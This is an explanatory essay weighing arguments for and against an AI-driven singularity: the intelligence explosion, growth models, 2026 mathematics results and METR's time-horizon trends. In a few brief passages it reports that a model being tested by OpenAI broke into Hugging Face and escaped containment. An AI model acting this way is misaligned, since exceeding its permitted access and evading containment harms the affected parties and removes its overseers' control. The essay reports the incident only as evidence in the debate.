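It would be much weaker evidence for 2045, because that forecast also depends on what happens inside the human body. In the MIT lecture, Kurzweil said that in the 2030s molecule-sized robots would enter the brain through its capillaries and connect it to the cloud. He had first expected the technology by about 2030. Nobody has yet built a robot that can do this, even in a mouse.

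## Other arguments for a rupture: self-improving machines and jumps in economic growth

Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on tiny robots in people's brains, but other arguments for a rupture don't. The best-known is that AI will design better AI, which will then design even better AI. Another is based on economic history, in which growth has twice become dozens of times faster. In 2026 several leaders of technology companies said that the singularity had already begun.

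### Good and Vinge

I. J. Good was a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing to break German codes during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

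Good thought that someone would probably build the machine before 2000. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building it early. In 1998 he still expected the explosion, but he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction".

His argument has a gap, because a machine that is better than any one person may still be worse than the thousands who built it. The usual answer is that software is easy to copy, so a company with one machine researcher could soon have a hundred thousand. Copying deals with the shortage of researchers, but the difficulty of finding improvements might still grow faster than the machines' ability.

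The philosopher David Chalmers spelled out some of the steps in 2010. He argued that people will build AI as intelligent as themselves, which will lead to AI more intelligent than any person, which will lead to AI as far above people in intelligence as people are above mice. The later steps require what he called an extendible method, a way of building AI that people or machines can improve to produce more intelligent AI. Copying a human brain cell by cell might not qualify, because it could reproduce human intelligence without showing how to improve on it.

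Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, is mainly about what people can predict. Human minds have produced all technological progress so far. Once greater minds take over that work, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded". The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, summarises his reasoning as the claim that predicting an agent requires being at least as clever as the agent. Vinge said he would be surprised if the shift to greater minds came before 2005 or after 2030.

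Vinge's reasoning proves less than he wanted. A beginner playing chess against the world champion can't predict the champion's moves but can safely predict who will win. People might likewise foresee some results of a superintelligence without foreseeing its methods, and they know that it would need energy and obey the laws of physics. Vinge made such predictions himself. According to the newsletter Telling the Future, he expected the end of "the human era" and thought that humanity might physically die out.

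### Why these arguments conflict with Kurzweil's

In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), Yudkowsky complained that people were mixing up three different ideas. He called Kurzweil's school Accelerating Change, Good's the Intelligence Explosion, and Vinge's the Event Horizon, after the boundary around a black hole. He wrote that the bold forms of these ideas conflict, but the modest forms support one another and all imply that technology can change the world faster than most people expect.

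Suppose AI matches the best human researchers in 2029, as Kurzweil expects. Kurzweil extends his curves smoothly through that year and reaches the singularity 16 years later. If Good is right, the curves should bend sharply upwards around 2029, because the researchers themselves start to improve, and the whole process might take only a few years. If Vinge is right, nobody can extend the curves past 2029.

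Kurzweil could reply that computers have helped to design computers for decades, so his curves already include the feedback. But people have done the hardest parts of that work, and the number and ability of human researchers change slowly. A trend recorded under that limit is a poor guide to what would happen without it. The fall in the price of computing since 1910 is therefore good evidence for Kurzweil's view but almost none for Good's.

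### The condition for an explosion

Whether self-improvement speeds up or fizzles out depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Let *A* be the capability of AI, starting at 1, and *R* the research effort that goes into improving it. A simple model of the growth rate is

(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *kRA*^(−*b*).

The constant *k* sets the speed, and *b* measures how quickly progress gets harder as AI improves. If AI does all the research, *R* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(1−*b*).

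Each time capability doubles, AI supplies twice as much effort, but the same effort produces a percentage improvement 2^*b* times smaller. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(*b*−1) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| *b* | First four doublings, in months | Time until AI is about 1,000 times as capable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 40 months |
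| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 2 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years |

With *b* = 0.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 12/(1 − 2^(−0.5)) months, or about 41 months. With *b* = 1, the extra effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty, and growth is exponential. With *b* = 2, AI improves by the same amount every year.

The formula becomes infinite after about 15 years if *b* is 0.9 but never does if *b* is 1.1, so researchers would have to measure *b* very accurately to rule out either result. The value of *b* could also change as AI improves.

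The model also assumes that research needs only more capable AI, but in practice researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a shortage of chips makes effective effort rise only with the square root of *A*, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(0.5−*b*). Setting *b* to 0.5, which earlier produced an explosion in 41 months, then gives ordinary exponential growth. Humans also still do some of the research, which slows the feedback further.

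Physical limits would stop growth well before the formula reached infinity. In the fastest case in the table, the twentieth doubling would take about 12 hours, but training a leading model takes weeks or months and building a chip factory takes years. If power use doubled each time capability did, a data centre that uses one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, would need more than the world's electricity supply after twelve doublings. Even a perfectly efficient computer would give off some heat whenever it erased information, and no signal inside it could travel faster than light.

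These limits rule out infinite growth but still allow a great deal of it, and ten doublings could transform the world even if an eleventh was impossible. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a gigawatt could power 50 million of them. This shows that physics permits far more intelligence per watt than engineers now get from chips.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, looks for earlier ruptures in the growth of the world economy. He divides human history into three eras by rate of growth. The output of hunters and gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years. Farming shortened the doubling time to about 900 years, and industry to about 15.

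The change to farming made growth about 280 times faster, and the change to industry made it another 60 times faster. A further jump of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months.

The cause Hanson favours for a jump in growth is a cheap software copy of a human brain. Raising and educating a worker takes about twenty years, while a factory can make computers to run such copies as fast as it gets the parts. If each copy earns its cost in three months, and its owner spends all the earnings on more copies, the number of workers doubles every three months. Growth this fast wouldn't require machines cleverer than the people they replaced.

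The pattern is weak evidence, because Hanson has only two jumps to compare. If each jump is smaller than the last by the same ratio, the next would make growth only 13 times faster, and the economy would double about every 14 months. That would still be extraordinary, but much slower than doubling every three weeks. The figures for the hunting era are also little more than guesses about population.

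The pattern is an even worse guide to timing. If hunting began two million years ago, output doubled about eight times before farming and then about eleven times before industry. World output has doubled about seven times since 1820, which suggests another jump in 15 to 60 years. But if the count starts with our own species, about 300,000 years ago, output doubled only once before farming and the pattern disappears.

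Other researchers have seen a single accelerating curve in the same history, with mixed results. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and the world's population is about 8.3 billion. Growth had begun to slow within a decade of their paper.

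For most of history, more people meant more inventions, which produced enough food for still more people. Growth slowed when richer families began to have fewer children, which broke this loop. That explanation may be more useful than the failed prediction of a date. AI could restore the loop, because a company that earns more money can run more machine researchers. This is a better argument for a jump than Hanson's three numbers because it explains what would cause one. It is also Good's feedback loop on the scale of a whole economy, so it again depends on how fast new ideas become harder to find.

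### Announcements that the singularity has begun

*Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects announcements by people who meant quite different things. Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity". In July he repeated the claim without defining the word, in reply to a post about recent advances and the break-in at Hugging Face.

Altman made the same announcement in a July podcast. He was delighted, and said that superintelligence had seemed a distant dream ten years earlier. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts his version with Kurzweil's. In a 2025 essay, Altman had described a "gentle" singularity, in which remarkable abilities arrive one after another and people get used to each. Almost any new ability could count as evidence for this version, and it is hard to think of an observation that would contradict it.

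Hassabis placed humanity only in the "foothills of the singularity". The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* dates the remark to May, and neither The Week nor Kahn quotes a definition or supporting evidence. His claim is much weaker than Altman's, since people can spend a long time in foothills and may never reach the top.

Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. They admitted that the term was "fuzzy", but cited Stripe's own figures in support. New sign-ups rose by 50 percent in a year, and the number of companies formed through its incorporation service more than doubled. The typical new customer in 2026 also earned 50 percent more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage. AI may well explain much of this. But Stripe's customers are mostly online businesses, and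 a boom in new companies falls far short of a singularity, which would mean the end of human affairs as we know them.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most detailed case on 17 October, in a lecture in Bangkok at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) defines the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep pace. Clark quotes Vinge in support, but his definition is weaker than Vinge's, which requires greater-than-human intelligence. Clark also still uses models. His lecture includes a scenario for American output in 2030, which Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) puts at $44 trillion.

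Clark starts from the problem that *b* represents. For fifty years, he says, countries have employed more and more researchers while each researcher has achieved less. He thinks AI can reverse this, and his first example is software. Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress.

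His next examples come from the sciences, where AI has designed viruses from scratch, proposed drugs that are now in trials, and operated laboratory equipment. In 2025, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to write about 300 complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked. The same year, rentosertib, a drug for scarred lungs that AI had helped to design, gave encouraging results in a trial of 71 patients, which is too few to establish that the drug works.

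### AI's results in mathematics

AI has advanced most visibly in mathematics, because mathematicians need no patients or laboratories and software can check their proofs. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down and produce infinite speeds. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours and found a way to make the equations fail. OpenAI estimated that a customer would have paid $15 million for the same work.

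The agents made the equations fail by adding a smooth outside force to the fluid. The official problem allows this, but many mathematicians care more about the case with no outside force. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole".

How much the agents found for themselves is also in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on closely related problems for almost a year, with a lot of help from AI. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's statement that rumours of solved prize problems prompted its attempt. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts he and Alpöge had put into its software. OpenAI told him the model didn't look up user data, but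 he says he got no answer about training.

The writer Richard Seymour considers the whole episode hype. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises his objections, including that nobody had peer-reviewed the work and that the Clay Institute still counted the problem as unsolved. But OpenAI had its proof translated into Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step of an argument. Although this check can't establish whose idea the proof was, or whether the theorem is the one people wanted, it is very good at finding the mistakes that human referees look for.

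In October OpenAI released 722 more papers from an unreleased model, on more than 370 open problems. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to work through them all.

The best-checked result came after Clark's lecture. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. This would mean that the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be.

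Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes the method. Alpöge, the mathematician, started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, found a substitute for a step that doesn't work with whole numbers, and relied on Claude for crucial parts of the rest. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and admitted that his own account of Claude's parts might make no sense. He published only the Lean code, because the machine's written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages.

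Within a day, other people had checked the code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses "full confidence" in the proof. Dozens of people compiled its 17 million lines without errors. Two separate programs confirmed that the final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis, not an easier statement that looked like it. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof. For two of these checkers, there is a formal proof, based on ordinary set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

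The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the delay is no reason to doubt the proof. The division of credit between Alpöge and Claude is less certain, because the evidence for it comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude.

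Clark's definition fits mathematics quite well, because machines are producing correct results faster than people can understand them. Good's definition requires much more, because his machine has to surpass people at everything, including designing better machines. A machine that can prove a theorem about prime numbers can't necessarily build a chip or run a drug trial. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, nevertheless responded to Alpöge's claim by warning that "superintelligence is arriving". He was talking about what future models could do.

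### The replies

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had answered Altman and Musk in the summer, before most of these results. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he complains that the executives never say what they mean by the term, then tries several definitions and argues that none has been met. Technology hasn't escaped human control, because people can still switch it off. People haven't merged with computers, as Kurzweil expects them to. AI can't do everything that the best people can. Marcus thinks it can do at most two of the ten tasks he once listed as a test, some of which require expert skill. He also points to employers who replaced staff with AI and then quietly hired people again. He considers Hassabis's "foothills" a safer description.

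Marcus is right that AI fails the stricter definitions. His point about the off switch is weaker, because he adds that greed stops companies from shutting their systems down, and a switch gives little protection if nobody is willing to use it. The mathematical results would also count against the prediction that AI would stay far below expert level for the rest of the decade.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney object, in an article reprinted in DT Next's *AI hype*, that today's models can't improve themselves because their weights stay fixed once training ends. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so, and making a better one takes a new training run that people have to start. This is true, but Good's machine only has to design a better successor, which could happen even if every model's weights were fixed. Their stronger point is that people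 still start and direct the work.

They also deny that AI and people are climbing a "single ladder" of intelligence. AI drafts contracts better than most people but fails at things any child can do, so they think it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent. This is a problem for Vinge, whose argument depends on a point at which machines overtake people. It matters less for the feedback loop, which requires machines that are good at AI research and could run even if they failed at simple tasks like tying shoelaces.

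Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of self-improvement but agrees that AI's inability to keep learning is a serious weakness. He says working with it is like having a brilliant recruit for whom every day is the first day on the job. The Week also quotes his comparison with someone who falls into a black hole, who crosses the event horizon without noticing anything unusual but can never return. If the comparison holds, daily life could still feel normal after the singularity has begun. It would feel just as normal if AI were an ordinary technology that was spreading slowly, so we can't use that feeling to judge which is happening.

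## The case that change will stay gradual

Gradualists can accept the recent results in mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known gradualists, think AI may keep improving quickly but that people will need decades to reorganise their work around it. In their original essay, they count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so they don't use "normal" to mean unimportant. Other gradualists argue that technological progress itself will slow down, because growth runs into limits or new ideas become harder to find.

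### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of AI into four stages. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Experiments, computing power, new ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Making the method reliable and useful |
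| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Learning what the tool is good for |
| Adaptation | Extremely personalised software | Changing organisations, laws and business models |

A better method doesn't automatically speed up the later stages. In an interview posted online by the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan says adoption depends on how fast people change their behaviour and companies find new business models.

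The gap between a method and a useful product can be wide. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that a widely used program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of the cases at their hospital. One of the program's clues was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and that clue is of little use when the doctor hasn't yet noticed the infection.

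Electricity is the classic example of slow adaptation. American factories could buy electric power from the 1880s, but the researcher Warren Devine estimated that motors supplied only about 5 percent of their mechanical power in 1899 and just over half in 1919. A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with one big motor brought little benefit. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, but the new layout often required a new building.

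Some barriers also have little to do with technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out that air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though keeping it has obvious drawbacks. They add that competition can cancel out the gains from AI. If the lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to produce twice as many documents, neither side is better off.

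### Why they reject superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. If it means a higher point on a single scale of intelligence, they doubt such a scale exists. If it means the power to reshape the world, they think intelligence alone can't provide it, because power also requires data, equipment and other people's cooperation. They also argue that biology doesn't fix what people can do, because people have always become more capable by using tools. They see AI as another tool, so they compare it with teams of people who have computers.

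This is a good objection to anyone who treats intelligence as a magic substance, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence. An AI that was much better than people at science, business and strategy would be dangerous even if nobody could give it an overall score. The comparison with human teams also matters less once the people no longer contribute anything. In chess, a strong player with a computer could once beat a computer playing alone, but today the player adds almost nothing.

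Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks are like chess in this respect. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, because most of the remaining error comes from chance, which extra calculation can't remove. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the best human forecasters still outperformed every AI model it tested, but it projected from the trend that AI would tie with them around the end of 2026. A tie would still be consistent with the prediction.

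The claim about persuasion looks weaker. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct quiz answers while a chatbot or another person tried to influence them. The chatbot was better at talking people into wrong answers, which cost them money. The human persuaders earned bonuses for success but were not trained in persuasion, so this wasn't quite the test Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

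They are less specific about the future of society. They expect 2027 to look much like 2025, but decline to describe 2035 or 2045. They also say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their theory, because it concerns AI's effects on society rather than its abilities. They do say that recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, would make them more likely to be wrong. In September 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to achieving this, and they expected outside bottlenecks to prevent superintelligence even if researchers succeeded.

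Narayanan and Kapoor call their own thesis almost tautological, and it would be very hard to refute by 2027. But they plan to turn the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, their project for testing AI agents, into a system that warns when agents become good enough to transform a particular field. This suggests a fairer test. If agents reach that level in accounting, for example, and accountancy firms look completely different three years later, adoption is faster than Narayanan and Kapoor think.

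### Misuse doesn't wait for adoption

Slow adoption does not protect anyone from criminals, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to change. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in a May 2026 essay on their website, so their argument about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They cite fuzzers, programs that find flaws in software on a scale no person could match. Although anyone can download them, fuzzers have become an important tool for defenders.

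They would rather strengthen defences than restrict which models companies can release. Freely available models are only months behind the best ones, they argue, so restrictions would gain little time. They want, for example, better security for hospitals and power grids, and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They admit that the US government is bad at this kind of work. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship, notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

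They are also confident that people can control AI systems without first solving alignment, the problem of making the systems pursue what people intend. In the 2025 guide they wrote that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against this view, because OpenAI failed to contain agents that it was testing.

### Modis and the search for a ceiling

Modis thinks technological change itself will slow down. He reviewed Kurzweil's 2005 book and knew its milestone data well because he had collected it. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) explains that Kurzweil took all fifteen of his lists of milestones from two of Modis's articles. Two of the lists were not independent of the rest, and another was an average of thirteen others.

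Modis's main objection to Kurzweil's exponentials is that natural growth follows an S-curve. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply until they run short of grass, and an epidemic spreads until it runs short of people to infect. Kurzweil's curves should therefore level off too, and in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) Modis tries to work out when.

Suppose growth along an S-curve has reached a fraction *p* of its ceiling. The exponential that matched the S-curve at the beginning is now higher by a fraction *p*/(1 − *p*). At 13 percent of the ceiling the gap is 15 percent, which Modis considers large enough for anyone to notice. He treats this as the latest point at which Kurzweil's "knee of the curve" could occur. Kurzweil says we are near the knee, so Modis concludes that technology can grow only about seven times further, or fourteen times if the knee comes earlier.

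The formula is correct, but the conclusion depends on the knee, which Modis himself says an exponential doesn't have. If the data still fit an exponential, they set a minimum for the ceiling but no maximum, so *p* could be 1 percent or a millionth, and the ceiling could be a hundred or a million times today's level.

Several of his ceilings have turned out to be too low. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow less than eightfold before the trend ended. A leading Intel processor that year had 3.1 billion, and Apple's M3 Max of 2023 had 92 billion, about thirty times as many. The ceiling can also change with the period he chooses. His curve for world population levels off at about 9 billion people if it covers the twentieth century, but at 1.75 trillion if it covers the past 2,000 years.

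Modis also wrongly forecast that American internet use would settle near 72 percent and that use outside the United States and the European Union would pause at 33 percent. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimates that about three-quarters of all people were online in 2025. Modis had allowed for a new wave of growth after a lull of about ten years, but that fits Kurzweil's view that a new S-curve starts where the old one ends.

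Modis has had successes too. In the late 1980s, when some people feared for the survival of the species, he fitted an S-curve to American deaths from AIDS. The curve levelled off at 2.3 percent of all deaths, and the actual figures followed it closely until 1995.

In a reply that appears with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil says he had made the same point about S-curves in his book. He writes that the number of internet users obviously has to stop growing, but that his law concerns quantities such as calculations per second per dollar. He dismisses Modis's evidence that American economic growth is slowing because economic output isn't an information technology. This is a weak answer, since Kurzweil included a graph of exponential American output in his own book.

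Modis answers that a series of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Kurzweil agrees that physics sets a final limit, but thinks computing can still improve trillions of times over. A trillionfold improvement takes about 40 doublings. That would take more than fifty years at one doubling every 16 months, roughly the average since 2000 on Kurzweil's figures.

In a short comment on the chapter, Vinge asks how much computing and software superhuman intelligence requires, which is the most important question. A ceiling on technology supports gradualists only if it is below that level. If technology levelled off after AI had become a thousand times more capable than people, the rise to that level would still feel like a rupture.

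Modis later returned to his milestones in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*. An exponential trend would have brought events as important as the internet in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he sees none. His S-curve puts the next one around 2033. But people may not recognise a milestone until much later. In 2012 Modis wrote that there was still no obvious candidate for a new milestone. That autumn a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the boom that led to today's AI.

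### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Economists have better evidence of a slowdown, because they have measured how much research an advance requires. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and colleagues treat growth as research effort multiplied by research productivity, the rate of progress per unit of effort. They estimate effort by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers.

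Moore's law is the best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent a year for decades, but by 2014 sustaining that growth took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by almost 7 percent a year. The paper reports similar declines in farming and medicine. Across the American economy, research productivity has halved about every 13 years since the 1930s.

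Growth can stay steady if research effort doubles every 13 years, but the number of human researchers can't keep doubling forever. UNESCO counted about nine million researchers worldwide in 2018. After ten doublings, or 130 years, the world would need more researchers than there are people alive today. AI could remove this limit, because companies can make as many copies of a machine researcher as their chips can run.

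The formula for self-improving AI, (1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *kRA*^(−*b*), can also describe this situation if *A* is output per person and *R* is research effort. If effort has to grow by 5.3 percent a year (doubling every 13 years) to keep output growing by 2 percent, *b* is 5.3/2, or about 2.7. The table shows what would then happen to growth.

| Research effort | Growth at the start | Growth after 20 years |
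|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 13 years | 2% | 2% |
| Stays the same | 2% | 1% |
| Rises tenfold at once, then stays the same | 20% | 1.7% |
| Doubles every year | 2% | 26% |

A tenfold increase in research would make people about 2.5 times as rich after 20 years, compared with 1.5 times under steady growth, but growth would end up slower than before. For a lasting rupture, the number of AI researchers would have to keep growing very fast, and there would have to be enough laboratories, materials and test patients to keep them busy.

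The result for chips is less favorable to gradualists. Research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year while the number of transistors grew by 35 percent, so *b* was only about 0.2, far below 1, the value at which self-improvement stops speeding up. Chips don't design themselves, and doubling the number of transistors doesn't double the amount of research done. But relative to the progress made, ideas have become harder to find much more slowly in computing than in the economy as a whole.

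### Doubts about long-range forecasting

Boden thought nobody had a sound basis for forecasting technology over such long periods. If she was right, neither Kurzweil's exponential nor Modis's S-curve is a useful guide to 2045.

Many failed predictions support her view. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could. Steady trends can also end suddenly. In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe how processor clock speeds rose for decades and then stalled in the 2000s, when manufacturers decided that further increases cost too much for too little benefit. They argue that AI companies could make a similar decision about building larger models, and that AI researchers have been terrible at predicting how far each approach would take them.

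But some forecasts succeed. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described how AI would develop up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate", although he was mostly wrong about the social effects. His success makes Boden's doubt less convincing for forecasts of the next five years, but not much less for forecasts of the next thirty.

The same doubt applies to gradualists, because their claim that AI will take decades to change society is also a long-range forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor partly avoid this problem by calling their view as much a prescription as a prediction. They think people should prepare to respond to surprises, which is sensible advice whether or not their forecast is right.

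### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

Software spreads faster than electricity did. A factory owner had to wait for a power line, but anyone with a phone can try a new AI model on the day it comes out. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. By May 2026, 62 percent of people surveyed in the United States said they used generative AI, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

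Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access is not the same as use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently had only 200 million a year later. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users turned to them on any given day. But they also report that this use rose dramatically with GPT-5, which switches to this reasoning automatically. OpenAI had removed a barrier to adoption with a software update, without waiting for users to change their habits.

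A more capable AI could remove many other barriers. An AI agent could rewrite a company's old software, move its records and teach the staff to use the new system, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it. New companies could also build themselves around AI and take customers from those that are slow to change.

AI can't give itself a medical licence or change the law, so the legal barriers might last longer. But governments can act quickly when they have a strong enough reason. In 2020, after the US government relaxed its rules because of Covid-19, remote medical appointments under Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, rose from about 840,000 a year to almost 53 million. Doctors had been able to make video calls for years, but it took an emergency to change the rules. Most companies that want to sell AI software won't have an emergency to prompt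 governments to act.

The 2026 LessWrong post *ai is not normal technology* grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. A slow start is weak evidence that change will stay gradual, because exponential and hyperbolic growth also start slowly.

AI research has the fewest barriers to adopting AI. The leading AI companies employ people who already know how to use the newest models, and don't need a regulator's permission to let an AI write code or run an experiment. Hospitals and courts could take decades to adapt while these companies change the way they work within months.

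## Is AI progress speeding itself up?

If AI is good at AI research, AI progress should already be speeding up. Believers in a rupture think this is happening, while gradualists expect bottlenecks to prevent it.

People on both sides often treat three claims as one: AI is improving fast, the rate of improvement is rising, and AI's own work is causing the rise. The evidence for the first is overwhelming, and there is good evidence that the rate rose around 2024. There is much less evidence that AI's own work has raised the rate, and a rupture through self-improvement depends on AI doing so.

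The phrase "recursive self-improvement" adds to the confusion. In a note for METR (2026), an American organisation that tests AI systems, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham point out that some people use it for any help AI gives to its own development. Others use it only when that help makes growth faster than exponential, or when AI does all the work. AI met the loosest of these definitions years ago but still doesn't meet the strictest.

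### The length of task that AI can finish

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in programming and AI research, and estimate how long each would take a skilled person. They run an AI model on the tasks and fit a curve to its success rate, which usually falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours. The model may need only ten minutes for them, and it may be very bad at other kinds of work that take a person five hours.

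METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. METR later corrected recent values downward by up to 20 percent. Even with the full 20 percent reduction, the horizon grew more than seventyfold in less than three years.

Models have improved quickly on other tests. In CORE-Bench, a model has to reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

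### How fast the horizon doubles

METR's doubling time is shorter when the count starts later. The UK's AI Security Institute published its own estimate in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), using a stricter horizon, at which models succeed 80 percent of the time. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead gave a range in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and Anthropic gave a rough figure in June.

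| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| AI Security Institute, 80% horizon | 4.2 months | 7-fold |
| Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead | 4 to 4.5 months | 6- to 8-fold |
| Anthropic | about 4 months | 8-fold |

All the recent estimates of the doubling time are much shorter than the old trend of seven months, so the horizon has probably been growing faster. But the exact rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, and its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent.

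Doubling times measured over shorter periods are even less reliable. In METR's January table, the implied doubling time was 50 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, 137 days between o3 and GPT-5, and 188 days between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These three figures are too uncertain to show that progress was slowing down sharply. METR's range for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and the upper value would shorten the last doubling time to 62 days.

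### Why METR's tasks no longer work

METR's tasks have become too easy for the best models. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. The January set has 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take eight hours or longer. METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

If a model completes most of the longest tasks, its success rate would fall to 50 percent only on tasks longer than any METR has tested. METR then has to estimate that length by extending the curve, and one more success or failure can change the estimate a lot. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and gave it a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, but it calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. In June it also said its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

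METR's measure stopped working just as AI companies began to hand over much more of their research to AI, so nobody can tell from METR's data whether this has made the horizon grow even faster since the spring of 2026.

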